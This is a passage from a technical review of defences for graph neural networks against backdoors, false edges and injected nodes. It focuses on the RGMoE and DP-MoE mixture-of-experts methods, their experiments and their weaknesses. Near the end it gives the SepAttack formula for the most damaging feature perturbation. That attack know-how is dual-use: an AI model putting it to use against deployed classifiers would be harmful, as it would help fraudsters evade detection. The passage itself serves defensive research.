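When the task was to predict which molecules inhibit HIV, replacing a GCN's layers with such mixtures raised the ROC-AUC (how well a model ranks positives above negatives) from 76.1% to 77.9%. But using the experts evenly doesn't guarantee that they differ. Deng, Wang and colleagues found in *Discriminative Mixture-of-Experts on Graphs with Reliable Expert Fusion* that experts in graph mixtures become very similar, that routers still end up using only a few of them, and that existing routers are uncertain about most nodes. This is a problem for a defence that relies on some experts resisting an attack that fools the others.

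### DP-MoE: experts with different amounts of noise

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed an earlier mixture mainly for node injection. In *Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation While Scaling Graph Learning*, they noticed that many defences cope with a few injected nodes but fail abruptly as the number grows. Their framework, DRAGON, first tries to remove the injected nodes' edges, using a network trained to predict which links belong in the graph. It then classifies the nodes with the mixture, called DP-MoE.

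"DP" stands for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to a calculation so that nobody can tell from the result whether one person's data was included. The noise also limits how far an attacker can shift the output by changing the input. In DP-MoE, each expert adds noise of a different strength to the node representations before multiplying them by its weights. On Cora, the model has ten experts, with noise levels rising in equal steps from 0.3 to 3.0, and the gate selects two experts for each node.

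A single noise level would force a compromise. Yuan and colleagues found that strong noise keeps accuracy steady as an attack grows but lowers it when there is no attack. With several experts, the gate can select low-noise experts for ordinary nodes and higher-noise experts for nodes whose neighbourhoods look heavily attacked.

In one test, the attacker injected 5,000 nodes into Flickr, each with up to 100 links:

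| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, 5,000 injected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GAT alone | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| GAT with edge removal | 50.2% | 33.7% |
| GAT with DP-MoE | 52.9% | 47.7% |
| GAT with both | 52.7% | 48.8% |

Most of the protection on Flickr came from the mixture. On AMiner, a larger citation network with only 100 features per node, the full framework's accuracy fell from 64.3% to below 50% under the heaviest attack. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of features. DRAGON reached 78.4% accuracy against PRBCD on Cora, compared with 64.5% for a GCN.

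Yuan and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks would be hard to optimise against DRAGON because an attacker can't compute gradients through the edge-removal step. This is weak reassurance, because Mujkanovic and colleagues routinely replaced such steps with smooth approximations when they designed attacks against older defences.

Noise also defends poorly against backdoors. The mixture trains on the poisoned graph with the noise active, so it learns from the false labels to respond to the trigger strongly enough to overcome the noise. DP-MoE stopped few backdoors in the tests in the next section.

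### Robust experts that the router does not use

Feng, Ma and Dai, who proposed RGMoE in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, first ran a backdoor attack on an ordinary graph mixture-of-experts model with 48 experts. About 20% of the experts kept the attack success rate below 20% when tested individually. But the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these robust experts, so it did no better than picking an expert at random.

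The way a sparse mixture trains may explain both figures. A node only affects the experts the router picks for it, so an expert that rarely gets poisoned nodes has little chance to learn the trigger. But the router trains on the same false labels, so when a robust expert gives a poisoned node its true label, that counts as an error. Training therefore steers nodes with triggers away from robust experts and towards experts that give the false label.

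RGMoE addresses the two problems in separate phases. The first trains the experts to depend on different neighbours, so that more of them still work under attack. The second retrains the router and leaves the experts unchanged. The router and each expert are two-layer GCNs with 32 hidden features. A model with 48 experts uses eight of them per node.

Experts that share an architecture do not naturally differ much. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles*, compared 20 ways of making GNNs differ, on 14 unattacked datasets. They mainly measured variety as the share of nodes that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. Changing only the random starting weights gave the least variety. Changing hyperparameters gave more, changing the architecture gave more still, and changing the training data gave the most.

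On Flickr, two GCNs trained on random halves of the training nodes disagreed in this sense on 10.9% of nodes. When one trained on nodes whose neighbours mostly share their label and the other on the rest, they disagreed on 42.7%. RGMoE gets some of this benefit because its router gives the experts different nodes to train on. Among the architectures that Deng, Yang and colleagues compared, the shallowest, which has no message-passing layers, differed most from the others. All of RGMoE's experts use message passing, so adding one that doesn't might be useful, since false edges cannot affect a model that ignores edges.

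### First phase: experts that rely on different neighbours

RGMoE first measures how much each of a node's neighbours matters to each expert. It uses the mutual information between the neighbour's representation and the representation that the expert produces for the node. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly for long vectors, so RGMoE trains a small network $T$ to estimate it. The network gets a pair of vectors $(x, y)$ and scores whether they belong together. In a real pair, $x$ comes from a neighbour and $y$ is the expert's output for the node. In a false pair, $x'$ comes from a randomly chosen node. The estimate is

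$$\hat{I} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\text{sp}(-T(x,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{false}}\big[\text{sp}(T(x',y))\big], \qquad \text{sp}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$$

Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, used this estimator for images. They note that it amounts to binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. If the expert's output contains no information about the neighbour, the network can only guess, and the estimate is −2 log 2, or about −1.39. If the network can always tell real pairs from false ones, the estimate approaches zero. Hjelm and colleagues found that this version works with few false pairs, which helps limit the computation needed to train RGMoE.

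For each node, RGMoE collects the values for all neighbours into one vector per expert. Feng, Ma and Dai call this the expert's logic. Two experts have similar logic if they depend on the same neighbours, so the first phase adds a penalty for similar vectors to the usual classification loss $L_c$. We can write the sum as

$$L_E = L_c + \lambda \sum_v \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\ \cos(I_v^i, I_v^j) - m\big)$$

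where $I_v^i$ is the vector of expert $i$ at node $v$, $m$ is a margin of similarity that goes unpenalised, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The balancing losses are added on top. The second sum compares only the experts that the router picked.

For example, suppose a node has four neighbours, and we rescale the estimates so that 0 means no influence. Expert A has the vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0) and expert B has (0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so A depends mainly on the first neighbour and B on the third. Their cosine similarity is 0.17/(0.812 × 0.819), or about 0.26. With a margin of 0.2, the penalty is about 0.06. Two experts with identical vectors would have a cosine of 1 and a penalty of 0.8, so training discourages this much more strongly. If the first neighbour is a trigger node, it probably fools A but not B.

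Older methods diversify the experts in a graph mixture through their node representations instead. This is less directly useful for security, because two experts can represent a node quite differently and still rely on the same trigger.

The example depends on the scale. If we add 0.5 to every entry of both vectors, the differences between neighbours stay the same, but the cosine rises from 0.26 to 0.82. Hjelm and colleagues chose their estimator to make mutual information large and say they were not concerned with its precise value. RGMoE, however, compares the values with each other, so the same margin can be strict or lenient depending on how the values are scaled.

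Mutual information can also overstate a neighbour's influence on an expert. In a graph with strong homophily, a neighbour resembles the node's other neighbours, so its features can help to predict an expert's output even if the expert hardly uses them. The vectors of two experts may then be more alike than their behaviour is.

A GCN expert has limited ability to favour one neighbour over another, because its neighbour weights depend only on link counts, which are the same for every expert. It can, however, learn which features to respond to. In the small graph from the first section, an expert that uses only the first feature (spam-like posting) gives the fake account a score of 1 whether or not the trigger node is attached. An expert that also gives the second feature a weight of −8 scores the account at −1 with the trigger attached, and so misclassifies it. The penalty encourages the mixture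 to keep both kinds of expert, but the classification loss favours the second, because the first disagrees with the label of every poisoned training node. The balance between the penalty and the loss depends on $\lambda$.

### Second phase: retraining the router

The second phase starts by looking for nodes that may have been attacked. For each node in the training graph, including those without labels, RGMoE compares the predictions of all $N$ experts with their average:

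$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_v^n,\ \tilde{y}_v\big), \qquad \tilde{y}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_v^n$$

Here $y_v^n$ holds the class probabilities that expert $n$ gives to node $v$. The score is zero if all experts agree and grows as they disagree more. Feng, Ma and Dai found that attacked nodes generally score much higher than clean ones. RGMoE flags every node whose score is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

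RIGBD's test is similar, but it gets varied predictions from a single model by dropping edges from the graph. RGMoE also doesn't need to infer a target class, so it can respond to attacks that have none. It replaces each flagged node's training label with the average prediction $\tilde{y}_v$, a soft label that spreads probability over several classes. The router is therefore no longer trained to treat a flagged node's false label as certain.

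The average may still favour the wrong class if most experts are fooled. RGMoE can therefore multiply the probability of the originally predicted class by a factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first class was the original prediction and $\rho$ is 0.3. The first entry becomes 0.18, the entries sum to 0.58, and rescaling gives a new label of about (0.31, 0.52, 0.17), where the second class has the highest probability.

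This gives the router more to learn from than RIGBD's retraining gives its model, which only learns to avoid the target class. If the robust experts mostly predict the true class, that class ranks second in the averaged prediction and first once the top class is shrunk. With more than two classes, the shrinking can also favour a wrong class, because it promotes whichever class ranks second.

The router then trains on

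$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v \in V_P} \ell(\hat{y}_v, \tilde{y}_v) + \frac{\gamma}{|V_C|}\sum_{v \in V_C} \ell(\hat{y}_v, y_v)$$

where $V_P$ contains the flagged nodes, $V_C$ the labelled nodes that were not flagged, $\hat{y}_v$ is the prediction of the whole mixture, $y_v$ is the given label and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. Feng, Ma and Dai tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.5, so the flagged nodes as a group count for two to ten times as much as the clean ones. As the experts are fixed, the router can lower this loss only by changing which experts it picks and how it weights them.

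The whole procedure is:

1. Train the experts, the router and the mutual-information network together, with the diversity penalty.
2. Run all experts on every training node and flag those with unusually high disagreement.
3. Give the flagged nodes soft labels and, optionally, shrink the originally predicted class.
4. Retrain the router alone.

At test time, RGMoE's router uses a node and its neighbourhood to choose experts, without measuring disagreement. It must therefore learn during training to recognise attacked nodes.

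### When nearly all experts are fooled alike

Disagreement between experts can reveal an attack only if some of them are not fooled. Suppose a fake account carries a trigger, each fooled expert assigns 95% probability to "genuine", and each robust expert assigns 95% to "fake". The table shows what happens in a mixture of 48 experts, with $\rho$ = 0.3 and "genuine" as the original prediction.

| Robust experts | Disagreement score | "Genuine" in the average | "Genuine" after shrinkage |
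|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.7 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 16.8 | 76% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 91% | 76% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 93% | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 85% |

With ten robust experts, about the number in the ordinary mixture, the node stands out clearly. But the soft label is almost evenly split, so the router learns to give an uncertain prediction instead of the right one. A smaller factor would help, and $\rho$ = 0.1 would lower the label's probability for "genuine" to 24%. With one robust expert, the node may not be flagged. If half the experts give an ordinary borderline node a 70% probability of being "genuine" and the other half give it 30%, that node scores 3.9, well above the attacked node's 2.5.

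The protection therefore depends on the first phase producing enough robust experts, and experts with different logic can still all fail. In the example with A and B, the penalty is nearly zero because one expert depends on the first neighbour and the other on the third. If the attacker controls both neighbours, both experts fail. The backdoor tests in *Backdoor or Manipulation?* allow triggers of up to three nodes, which is close to the average number of real neighbours per node in Cora. An attacker who knows about the mixture could also train one trigger against many experts at once, or try to influence the router, which is also a GCN and takes in the same false neighbours.

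### Nodes with one or two neighbours

For a node with a single neighbour, an expert's vector has only one entry. Any two such vectors with positive entries point the same way, so their cosine similarity is always 1 and training cannot lower the penalty.

If the node counts as one of its own neighbours, as in the mixture by Wang and colleagues, the vector has two entries, so one expert can rely on the node's own features and another on the neighbour. But vectors with two non-negative entries all lie within a quarter of a circle, and a cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so at most two of them can be that far apart. RGMoE picks eight experts per node. If they split evenly into two groups, with identical logic within each group, 12 of the 28 pairs still share the same logic.

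Attackers also prefer these nodes, which TDGIA's score favours. When an attacker attaches three nodes to an account with one real friend, the false neighbours outnumber the account and its friend combined. Only experts that respond to features the attacker left alone are likely to withstand the attack.

### When the graph is clean

A threshold one standard deviation above the mean will flag some nodes in almost any graph, even one that hasn't been attacked. If the scores were normally distributed, it would flag about 16% of nodes. Real scores can't fall below zero and probably have a long upper tail, which would change the share somewhat. An exponential distribution, for example, would give 13.5%.

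The share is also high compared with a typical attack. In the backdoor tests on OGB-Arxiv, the attacker could poison 3% of the nodes. If RGMoE flagged 16% and caught every poisoned node, about four in five flagged nodes would still be clean. CoGBD has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it always flags 3%.

Wrongly flagging a clean node does little harm if RGMoE uses the plain average, since the right class usually keeps the highest probability. The shrinkage is riskier because, with $\rho$ = 0.3, it changes the leading class whenever the highest probability is less than 3.3 times the second highest. A clean node with an average of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) then gets a label that favours the wrong class. The damage is limited because the experts do not change and the unflagged nodes keep their original labels. But the nodes on which experts disagree are likely to include those whose neighbours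 belong to other classes, such as fraudsters who deal mostly with honest customers, and mistakes on these nodes matter most in fraud detection.

Heavy attacks cause the opposite problem. Changing 10% of Cora's edges can directly affect up to 1,086 nodes, or 40% of the graph, and more through their neighbours. If many nodes have high scores, the mean and standard deviation rise, which raises the threshold. In a simplified case where all attacked nodes have the same high score and all clean nodes score zero, the threshold separates the two groups only if fewer than half the nodes are attacked.

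If the attacker acts only at test time, the training graph is clean and the flagged nodes are just those that are hard for the experts. RGMoE still has its diverse experts, which give it an advantage over RIGBD in this setting. However, its router has learned only from natural disagreement between experts, and must treat attacked nodes in a similar way without having been trained on any.

### Computing costs

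RGMoE's running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. In the table, $n$ is the number of nodes, $d$ the average number of links per node, $L$ the number of layers, $h$ the number of hidden features, $N$ the number of experts and $K$ the number that run for each node.

| Step | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Router | $O(Lhnd + nN)$ | Training and test |
| Chosen experts | $O(LhndK)$ | Training and test |
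| Mutual-information network | $O(Lhnd)$ | Training |
| Diversity penalty | $O(LndK^2)$ | Training |
| Disagreement scores and soft labels | $O(nN)$ | Training |

On OGB-Arxiv, $nd$ is about 2.3 million. With two layers, 32 hidden features and eight chosen experts, the experts' term comes to about 1.2 billion. The diversity penalty adds about a quarter of that, because its term has a second factor of $K$ = 8 in place of $h$ = 32. These figures are rough because the notation leaves out constant factors.

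A method that works with all pairs of nodes, such as Pro-GNN, has to handle about 28.7 billion entries on the same graph. The gap widens as graphs grow. On a graph with ten times as many nodes and the same number of links per node, RGMoE needs ten times as much computation, while the number of pairs rises a hundredfold. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, SVD-GCN and a version of GNNGuard both ran out of memory on Flickr with a 32 GB graphics card. They list the memory needs of SVD-GCN and GNNGuard as quadratic in the number of nodes. For GNNGuard, the quadratic growth must come from the implementation, because the method itself compares only linked nodes.

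RGMoE still takes more computation than one GCN of the same width, because each prediction uses eight experts and a router. Wang and colleagues show that $k$ experts take about as much computation as a single layer if each expert's hidden size is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. By that rule, RGMoE's eight experts with 32 hidden features take about as much computation as one GCN with 90. The other 40 experts take little memory to store, since all 48 together have about 260,000 weights on OGB-Arxiv.

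The $O(nN)$ for the disagreement scores covers only comparing the experts' predictions. To produce those predictions, RGMoE must run all 48 experts on every training node, which is about six times the usual work, but it does this only once, between the two phases.

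## RGMoE: what its experiments show

Feng, Ma and Dai tested RGMoE against three backdoors (GTA, UGBA and DPGBA), an edge manipulation attack (PRBCD) and a node injection attack (TDGIA). It stopped the backdoors almost completely. Its lead over other defences was smaller against edge manipulation and node injection, and on Cora two older defences often did better against edge manipulation.

### The test design

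The backdoor tests use Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-Arxiv and follow the usual protocol, with triggers of at most three nodes. The attacker can poison 5% of the nodes, or 3% on OGB-Arxiv. These budgets are large. On Pubmed and Flickr, the model trains on labels for 20% of the nodes, so the attacker can poison roughly one node for every four labelled ones. On OGB-Arxiv, 3% is about 5,000 nodes, while Zhang and Dai poisoned 565 when they introduced DPGBA.

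For edge manipulation, PRBCD changes 3%, 5% or 10% of the edges. For node injection, TDGIA adds 40 nodes with three links each to Cora, 5,000 with ten links each to Flickr and 1,000 with 50 links each to OGB-Arxiv. Feng, Ma and Dai report no results for Pubmed under either attack. They measured accuracy on "poisoned" graphs, so the changed edges and added nodes were probably present during training. If so, the tests don't cover attacks that begin only after training.

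Every result is an average over three runs. Besides RGMoE, the experiments test only GNNGuard, SoftMedian and DP-MoE against all three kinds of attack. They test Prune, outlier detection and RIGBD only against backdoors, and RGCN and SimPGCN only against false edges and injected nodes.

### Backdoors

The table gives attack success rates on the smallest and the largest dataset.

| Defence | GTA, Cora | UGBA, Cora | DPGBA, Cora | GTA, OGB-Arxiv | UGBA, OGB-Arxiv | DPGBA, OGB-Arxiv |
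|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 100% | 98.7% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| GNNGuard | 98.8% | 99.4% | 37.5% | 40.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% |
| SoftMedian | 24.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 41.0% | 53.1% | 39.6% |
| Prune | 4.7% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 8.6% | 99.1% | 21.3% |
| Outlier detection | 32.9% | 36.0% | 95.0% | 11.3% | 64.1% | 98.3% |
| RIGBD | 2.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 49.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DP-MoE | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.8% | 30.7% | 83.7% | 99.8% |
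| RGMoE | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

RGMoE's highest attack success rate (ASR) across the four datasets was 3.2%, for GTA on OGB-Arxiv. On Cora, about 270 test nodes carry a trigger, so an ASR of 0.7% means the attack succeeded on two of them.

GNNGuard and SoftMedian, the two defences built for false edges, performed very differently. UGBA had an ASR of at least 98% against GNNGuard on every dataset, as expected, because its triggers resemble their targets. SoftMedian held the ASR between 14% and 53% in 11 of the 12 tests, although it does not look for backdoors. The exception was DPGBA on Flickr, which had an ASR of 99%, perhaps because its triggers were close to the median there.

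RIGBD came within five points of RGMoE in 11 of the 12 tests, and its only clear failure was against GTA on OGB-Arxiv. For someone who worries only about backdoors with extra nodes and false labels, these results give little reason to prefer RGMoE. They also add to the conflicting evidence on RIGBD, which did far worse when the designers of PRAETORIAN and SimGuard tested it. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, because a defence often works best when the people running it know how to set it up. Dai's *Publications* lists Dai as a co-author of the papers that introduced RIGBD, UGBA and DPGBA.

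The ASR of zero on Flickr is weaker evidence than it looks because, as in the CoGBD tests, a model that gives nearly every clean node the most common label can have an ASR of zero without resisting the attack. SoftMedian probably did this, since its clean accuracy was 40.32% under all three backdoors, with no variation between runs. RGMoE's clean accuracy was between 42.1% and 45.7%, so it did more than guess one label, but under GTA it beat a constant guess by less than two points.

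Feng, Ma and Dai did not measure how many attacked nodes got their correct label back, which a low ASR alone can't show.

### False edges

Here are the accuracies under PRBCD. On the clean graph, an undefended GCN reached 44.2% on Flickr, 64.5% on OGB-Arxiv and 85.3% on Cora.

| Dataset | Edges changed | No defence | GNNGuard | SoftMedian | RGCN | SimPGCN | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
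| Flickr | 3% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 47.3% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Flickr | 5% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% | 46.8% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Flickr | 10% | 38.0% | 40.4% | 42.7% | 43.5% | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 3% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 5% | 46.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 50.7% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 10% | 34.5% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 36.6% | 35.3% | 39.9% |
| Cora | 3% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 73.8% | 77.2% | 76.7% |
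| Cora | 5% | 65.5% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 68.2% | 70.9% | 70.1% |
| Cora | 10% | 56.0% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 58.6% | 63.5% | 64.9% |

On OGB-Arxiv, RGMoE beats every other defence, but most of the damage remains. Changing 10% of the edges lowers the undefended GCN's accuracy by about 30 points. RGMoE recovers 5.4 of those points, which leaves it 24.5 points below the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph.

RGMoE's lead over the GCN on OGB-Arxiv is also nearly constant, at 4.8, 4.6 and 5.4 points. Most of this lead is probably due to resistance to the attack rather than higher accuracy in general, because RGMoE's clean accuracy on the same dataset was at most 1.3 points higher than the GCN's in the backdoor tests. RGMoE seems to help against the first false edges and then lose accuracy about as fast as the GCN.

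The Flickr results are harder to interpret. RGMoE lost only 0.9 points between the smallest and the largest attack, compared with 4.3 for the GCN, which suggests some resistance. But much of its lead of 9 to 12 points over the GCN may come simply from using a mixture of experts. In one of the backdoor tests on Flickr, an ordinary mixture with none of RGMoE's protection had a clean accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 38.2% for a single GCN.

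Several of the other defences hardly seem to work on Flickr. SoftMedian's accuracy was 42.71% at both the 5% and 10% budgets and under TDGIA. This would happen if it gave every node the same label, because no attack could then lower its accuracy.

On Cora, SoftMedian did better than RGMoE at all three budgets and GNNGuard did better at two, according to results in an appendix to the RGMoE paper. The main text's claim that RGMoE beats all the other methods at every budget refers to Flickr and OGB-Arxiv. RGMoE may compare less well on Cora because nodes there have far fewer links on average than in the other two graphs, which leaves its experts fewer different neighbours to rely on.

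### Injected nodes

| Dataset | GCN, clean graph | GCN | GNNGuard | SoftMedian | RGCN | DP-MoE | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 44.2% | 43.2% | 44.9% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 42.7% | 49.6% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.1% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 61.8% | 63.3% |
| Cora | 85.3% | 69.8% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 80.6% |

RGMoE had the highest accuracy on all three datasets under TDGIA. On Cora, it led GNNGuard by only 0.14 points, less than the difference one test node would make. On Flickr, it was half a point ahead of RGCN, a much older method that adaptive attacks had already weakened.

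The attack was mild on the larger graphs, where an undefended GCN lost 1.0 point on Flickr and 3.5 points on OGB-Arxiv. DP-MoE scored 42.7% on Flickr here but 47.7% in the test by Yuan and colleagues, even though each injected node in that test had up to 100 links instead of ten. The two experiments used different underlying GNNs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but DP-MoE may not have been at its best in the RGMoE tests.

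On Flickr and OGB-Arxiv, RGMoE is more accurate under attack than the GCN is on the clean graph. The attack may still have lowered RGMoE's accuracy, but this can't be checked because RGMoE's accuracy on a clean graph is missing from both this table and the one for false edges.

Feng, Ma and Dai also leave it unclear which version of TDGIA they ran. They describe it as including a term that keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours, but Chen and colleagues introduced that term later, as an addition to existing attacks. GNNGuard's good result on Cora suggests that the injected nodes there were not very similar to their neighbours.

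### From 12 experts to 48

Feng, Ma and Dai varied the size of the mixture from 12 experts to 48, with the router always selecting a sixth of them. With 12 experts, DPGBA's attack success rate was above 25% on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv and varied widely between runs, but it fell close to zero on all three with 48. Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The paper's explanation is that a larger pool contains more experts that the trigger does not fool. This is plausible, but the number of active experts per node also rose from two to eight. If one of two active experts is fooled, the prediction is already in doubt, whereas eight experts can outvote a few fooled ones. Varying the pool size while keeping eight experts active would separate the two effects.

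The RGMoE experiments also retuned the strength of the diversity penalty ($\lambda$) and the weight of clean nodes in the router's retraining ($\gamma$) for each size of mixture. On OGB-Arxiv under DPGBA, the ASR was below 20% for every tested $\lambda$ above 0.03, and near zero for some combinations. A real defender can't measure the ASR, because that requires the attacker's trigger. Clean accuracy hardly changed with $\lambda$ in this test, so it can't guide the choice either. The defender could plant a backdoor in a copy of the graph and tune against that, but the best settings for one attack may not suit another.

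### What the two components contribute

Feng, Ma and Dai tested what the diversity penalty and the retrained router each do by removing the penalty, replacing the router with a random choice of experts, or removing both. Each cell below gives the ASR followed by clean accuracy, in percent.

| Attack | Dataset | Neither part | Penalty only | Router only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 79.6 / 89.9 | 72.9 / 84.6 | 75.4 / 91.5 | 0.7 / 85.7 |
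| GTA | Pubmed | 72.5 / 88.3 | 72.1 / 88.1 | 2.1 / 89.6 | 1.5 / 87.5 |
| GTA | Flickr | 100 / 49.4 | 70.6 / 37.7 | 100 / 49.2 | 0.02 / 42.1 |
| GTA | OGB-Arxiv | 79.6 / 61.2 | 78.7 / 60.5 | 18.4 / 62.5 | 3.2 / 57.5 |
| DPGBA | Cora | 77.8 / 91.5 | 61.2 / 86.2 | 75.4 / 91.2 | 0.3 / 88.3 |
| DPGBA | Pubmed | 82.2 / 82.4 | 25.3 / 79.6 | 82.0 / 81.1 | 0.6 / 82.6 |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 77.3 / 44.6 | 76.1 / 44.9 | 6.3 / 45.6 | 0.01 / 45.1 |
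| DPGBA | OGB-Arxiv | 97.6 / 61.3 | 2.0 / 61.3 | 90.9 / 60.8 | 0.02 / 62.1 |

On Cora, the part of RGMoE that produces robust experts and the part that routes inputs to them each do very little alone, but together they remove the backdoor. This fits the design, because the defence needs both robust experts and a router that uses them.

The other datasets show no clear pattern. On Pubmed, the router alone is enough against GTA but useless against DPGBA, while on Flickr the reverse is true. Feng, Ma and Dai suggest that large datasets naturally produce more robust experts, which makes the router less important. The DPGBA results on OGB-Arxiv support this, but the GTA results do not, since GTA's ASR without the router was 71% on Flickr and 79% on OGB-Arxiv. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would need both parts.

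All of these comparisons use backdoors. Nobody has reported how RGMoE does against PRBCD or TDGIA with the penalty or the router removed, so we don't know whether they help against false edges and injected nodes, or whether an ordinary mixture of experts would do as well.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Feng, Ma and Dai conclude that RGMoE becomes more robust without losing accuracy on clean nodes. This holds against a single GCN, which RGMoE matches or beats in nearly every backdoor test. But RGMoE runs eight experts per node, so a mixture of experts without the protective parts is a fairer comparison.

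Under GTA, removing both parts of RGMoE's protection raises clean accuracy from 42.1% to 49.4% on Flickr and from 57.5% to 61.2% on OGB-Arxiv. Under DPGBA, the full model's clean accuracy is about three points lower than that of the mixture without both parts on Cora, and slightly higher on the other three datasets.

The diversity penalty seems to lower accuracy. Under GTA, removing only the penalty raises accuracy on every dataset, by two to seven points. The penalty pushes experts to use different neighbours even where they would all do best using the same ones. Feng, Ma and Dai found that a stronger penalty hardly affects clean accuracy, but they tested this with DPGBA on OGB-Arxiv, one of the cases where the defence doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

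Losing seven points may still be worthwhile on Flickr, where the unprotected mixture had an attack success rate of 100%, but it is less worthwhile for a platform that nobody is attacking. Feng, Ma and Dai don't report how many points the protection loses on a graph with no poisoned nodes.

### Inconsistent figures and small gaps

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. RGMoE's clean accuracy on Cora under GTA is 89.68% in the main results and 85.68% in the results for the separate parts, with the same standard deviation of 3.50, so one of them is probably a typing error. Depending on which figure is correct, the defence lowers clean accuracy there by 0.2 or 4.2 points. For Pubmed under DPGBA, the two figures are 83.75% and 82.61%, and the second is identical to the figure for UGBA and has the same standard deviation. The clean GCN on OGB-Arxiv scores 64.45% in one table and 62.29%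 in another, perhaps because the random splits differ.

None of this affects the main result on backdoors, where RGMoE and most other defences are tens of points apart. It matters more for false edges, injected nodes and clean accuracy, where conclusions often depend on differences of two or three points.

Test setup can matter as much as gaps of that size. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* covers more than 453,000 experiments, with five random splits of each dataset and three runs per split. It tuned every attacked model on clean validation data and found that the choice of target nodes and the training of the attacked model could completely change how effective an attack seemed. Feng, Ma and Dai trained all the other methods for 200 rounds with one learning rate but tuned RGMoE's own settings more closely. The benchmark also includes two graphs where linked nodes tend to differ,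 and RGMoE has no results on such graphs.

### Attacks missing from the tests

The most important omission is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. None of the five attacks was designed to defeat RGMoE, although Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks as the gold standard for testing any defence.

Feng, Ma and Dai also ran each attack separately and trained a new model each time. Their results therefore support RGMoE as one method that works against three attacks, but don't show how well a single trained model would perform if somebody planted a backdoor and also added false edges. Many false edges could, for instance, raise the threshold for flagging nodes, so that poisoned nodes go unflagged.

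The experiments include no MLP baseline, so we can't tell whether RGMoE's 39.9% on OGB-Arxiv is better than what a model would score by ignoring the links. The backdoor tests include neither clean-label attacks nor feature triggers such as SPEAR.

### SepAttack: changing features after training

An attacker can also leave the links and the training data alone and change only the features of existing nodes at test time. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out the most damaging way to do this for a GCN without nonlinear functions. In that simplified model, a change $\Delta X$ to the features shifts the output by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ is the averaging matrix, $L$ is the number of layers and $W$ is the product of all the layers' weights.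 If the squared changes can add up to at most $\gamma$, the best attack is

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\|\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\|}\;w_1^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $w_1$ is the combination of features to which $W$ responds most strongly. Every node's features move along the same line, by an amount proportional to the square root of its number of neighbours (itself included). The first factor depends only on the graph and the second only on the model, hence the "separation" in the title.

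This works so well because averaging does not weaken it. Since $\tilde{A}\mathbf{1}$ is just the list of neighbour counts,

$$\hat{A}\,\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

so the pattern comes out of each layer exactly as it went in. In the small graph from the first section, the fake account and its two neighbours all have the value +1. If the attacker raises one value and lowers another by the same amount, the mean stays at 1. If the attacker lowers all three by 1.1, the mean falls to −0.1 and the account passes as genuine. The three accounts still have identical features, so GNNGuard and SoftMedian have no odd neighbour to play down.

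Mafi and colleagues call the attack SepAttack. At the largest budget they used, it reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 16.0% on Cora and from 78.1% to 40.6% on Pubmed. At that budget on Cora, the attack moves the average node's features by a distance of only about 0.2, whereas adding one word to a paper would move them by 1. But the attacker has to change every node's features by fractional amounts, while Cora's real features are all 0 or 1.

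A second version, closer to what the owner of a fake account could do, flips up to five features to get one chosen node misclassified. On Cora, it succeeded for 23.0% of targets and took 5 milliseconds per target, compared with 19.5% and 352 milliseconds for Nettack restricted to features. Changing only the neighbours' features still succeeded for 19.0% of targets.

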